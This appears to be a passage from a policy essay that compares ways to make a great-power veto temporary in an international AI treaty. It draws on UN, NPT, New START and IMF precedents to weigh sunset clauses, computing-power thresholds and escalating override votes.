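Two of the five vetoes have passed to new holders without any amendment to the UN Charter. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The Nationalists lost their veto along with their seat. The permanent members could not block this, because the Assembly treated it as a question of representation.

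The Soviet Union's veto passed to Russia without a Security Council vote. On 24 December 1991 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, informed the UN that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its seat on the Council. Most of the other former Soviet republics had agreed to support this, and no government formally objected. Ukraine challenged Russia's right to the seat in 2022, but Russia kept it. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members.

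In each of these changes a successor was ready to take over the veto, so they offer no method for removing one. They do show that a government can keep a veto long after losing the power that justified it. From the end of 1949 until 1971, a government that controlled little more than Taiwan could block Security Council decisions on behalf of China. An AI treaty that named its veto holders could have the same problem if one of them fell far behind in the technology.

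### Clauses that reopen a bargain

At San Francisco, the great powers offered the smaller states a later review of the UN Charter. Article 109(3) put a proposal for a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955 if none had met by then. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Security Council members could call the conference.

In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the review conference "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to choose one. The Council agreed the next month, with only the Soviet Union voting against. The conference has never met, and the veto has continued. No permanent member had to veto the conference, because the promise set a date for deciding whether to hold a review but no consequence if governments kept putting it off.

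The Non-Proliferation Treaty contained a stronger clause. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but some of the countries that would have to renounce nuclear weapons did not want to do so permanently. The treaty therefore required a conference 25 years after it took effect, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The five recognised nuclear powers had no veto over this decision.

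The conference met in New York in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, after more than 100 countries had sponsored a Canadian proposal to do so. Most members thought the treaty made them safer, despite its unequal terms. In return for extending it, they obtained a promise to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996, stronger reviews every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never come into force, and the zone has not been created.

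The non-nuclear states had only one chance to use this leverage. After 1995 they could complain at each review that the nuclear powers had not disarmed, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. If they had chosen renewable 25-year terms, the next decision would have come in 2020.

New START shows the opposite danger, that an expiry date can end a whole treaty. Its initial term was ten years from February 2011, with one extension of up to five years allowed. The United States and Russia agreed to the full five years two days before the treaty would have expired in 2021. No further extension was available, and in February 2026 the limits on their weapons ended, along with the commission that oversaw them. A sunset clause in an AI treaty should therefore end only the veto and leave the training limits and inspections in place.

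In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount it commits to the Fund. The members must review quotas at least every five years, but changing them takes 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change. A member's quota also cannot change without that member's consent.

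These reviews have moved some votes towards China and other growing economies. Members agreed on the largest recent shift in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed approving it. The review that ended in 2023 proposed raising all quotas by half, which would leave every country's share unchanged. The Fund's own formula would give China roughly twice its present share.

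The United States has also kept its veto at the IMF even though its share of the votes has fallen. In 1978, when the US share was falling towards 20%, members raised the majority needed to amend the IMF's rules from 80% to 85%. If they had kept the old threshold, the United States would eventually have lost its power to block amendments. A regular review does little to remove a veto if the country that holds it must agree to the result.

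### Three designs for a temporary veto

An AI treaty could avoid a ratification requirement like the one in Article 108 by providing for the end of the veto in its original text. The United States and China would consent once, when they joined, and the clause would take effect without further ratification. The table compares three ways to do this on a council of 15 that needs nine votes for a decision.

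| Design | Could the holder block its own loss? | Would the United States accept it at the start? | Would China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes end after seven years unless ten members vote to renew them for seven more | Not by voting, though it could threaten to leave | Perhaps, if it could leave when the veto ended | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| A state keeps its veto while it has at least 10% of the world's AI computing power | Only if it could influence the count or change the threshold | Probably | Only if American export controls could not push it below the threshold |
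| Twelve members can override a veto, with one more vote needed after each override | Only with three allies at first | For inspections, perhaps; for training limits, no | The same |

Under a sunset clause, a veto ends unless the council votes to renew it, so a state cannot keep its veto by blocking a decision. The renewal vote must itself be free of vetoes. Otherwise, the United States and China could each end the other's veto by blocking its renewal.

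The treaty should also require the council to renew both vetoes or neither. If the council voted on each country separately, a majority friendly to Washington could keep the American veto and remove the Chinese one. China would not join on those terms. With a joint vote, the United States could help end China's veto only by giving up its own.

The main weakness is that a veto holder can still threaten to leave. As the seventh year approached, China could announce that it would withdraw if its veto ended, and the other members would have to choose between an agency with a Chinese veto and one without China. The 1995 conference suggests they would renew the veto. France's boycott in 1965, six months before the Treaty of Rome was due to end unanimity in many areas, suggests they might restore a veto even without a vote.

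The clause would be useful even if it led to renewal, because the other members could ask for something in return, such as more inspections or a lower training limit. They would keep that leverage only if the treaty ruled out an indefinite extension. A shorter term would let them use it more often, which matters because the technology changes quickly. At the rate the MIRI draft cites, the computation needed for a given capability falls more than 2,000-fold in seven years.

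Each government's view of a sunset clause would depend partly on how long it expected the AI race to last. A government that expected the decisive period to end within seven years might accept losing its veto afterwards, since it would have had protection when it most needed it. But in that case the other members would gain little from the veto's end. A government that expected decades of competition would fight harder over the clause. American senators could also protect themselves by requiring the United States to withdraw if its veto lapsed, which would make every renewal vote a vote on American membership.

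A treaty could make states requalify for the veto by tying it to their AI capacity, which would keep it with the states whose participation the agency most needed. The nearest precedent is the IAEA, whose statute reserves board seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". But the outgoing board decides which members these are, and its list has changed little. If an AI agency's council certified each state's computing power in the same way, a veto holder could block a finding that it no longer qualified. To prevent this, the treaty would need to set a formula, have independent auditors apply it, and make their result take effect automatically.

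The choice of threshold could decide whether China has a veto. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. On those figures, both countries would have a veto at a 10% threshold, but only the United States would at 20%. Even with a 10% threshold, China would lose its veto if it added no chips while computing power elsewhere grew by 60%. The United States could therefore try to remove China's veto by restricting China's supply of chips.

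Granting vetoes to the two states with the most computing power would remove this danger, as long as no third country overtook China. It would also remove most of the reason for requalifying. Alternatively, a state could keep its veto for several years after falling below the threshold, which would give it time to recover and mean that export controls took longer to strip it of its veto.

The rule would reward a state for declaring its data centres, since hidden chips would not count towards its veto. But it would also reward the state for buying more chips than it needed, which conflicts with an agreement meant to limit them. The treaty would have to specify which state gets credit for an American company's data centre in the Gulf, or one that a Chinese company rents there. If the Gulf state got the credit, it might qualify for its own veto, and a third veto could make agreement harder.

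In April 2026, Austria mentioned letting the General Assembly override vetoes among the reforms worth considering. An AI agency could give this power to its council and make each override harder than the last. For example, overriding a state's first veto might take 12 of the 15 members, its second 13 and its third 14. After that, the state's vetoes could not be overridden until five years after the first override. The other members could then overrule a great power on something important, but not routinely.

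At first the holder would need three other members to withhold their votes, then two, and then one. Between October 2023 and September 2025, for example, the United States vetoed six draft resolutions on Gaza, which received 12, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 14 votes. If members had voted the same way under this rule, only the first, second and fourth would have passed. China would have had more protection in September 2026, when it and Russia vetoed the draft to keep the experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. That draft received only 11 votes.

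Because of those Gaza votes, the United States would refuse to let such a council limit American training runs. China would have its own examples, such as the 13-to-2 votes on Syria and North Korea. Even if both states accepted the rule, the first override on a training limit might drive the losing state out of the agency, as the report on Manchuria drove Japan out of the League.

With an override for inspections, the United States and China would concede less than they already have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. A vetoed inspection would go ahead only if 12 of 15 members voted for it. Inspectors would have considerably less power than under the Convention, but a government that is willing to admit them to a chemical plant and not yet to an AI laboratory might accept this arrangement.
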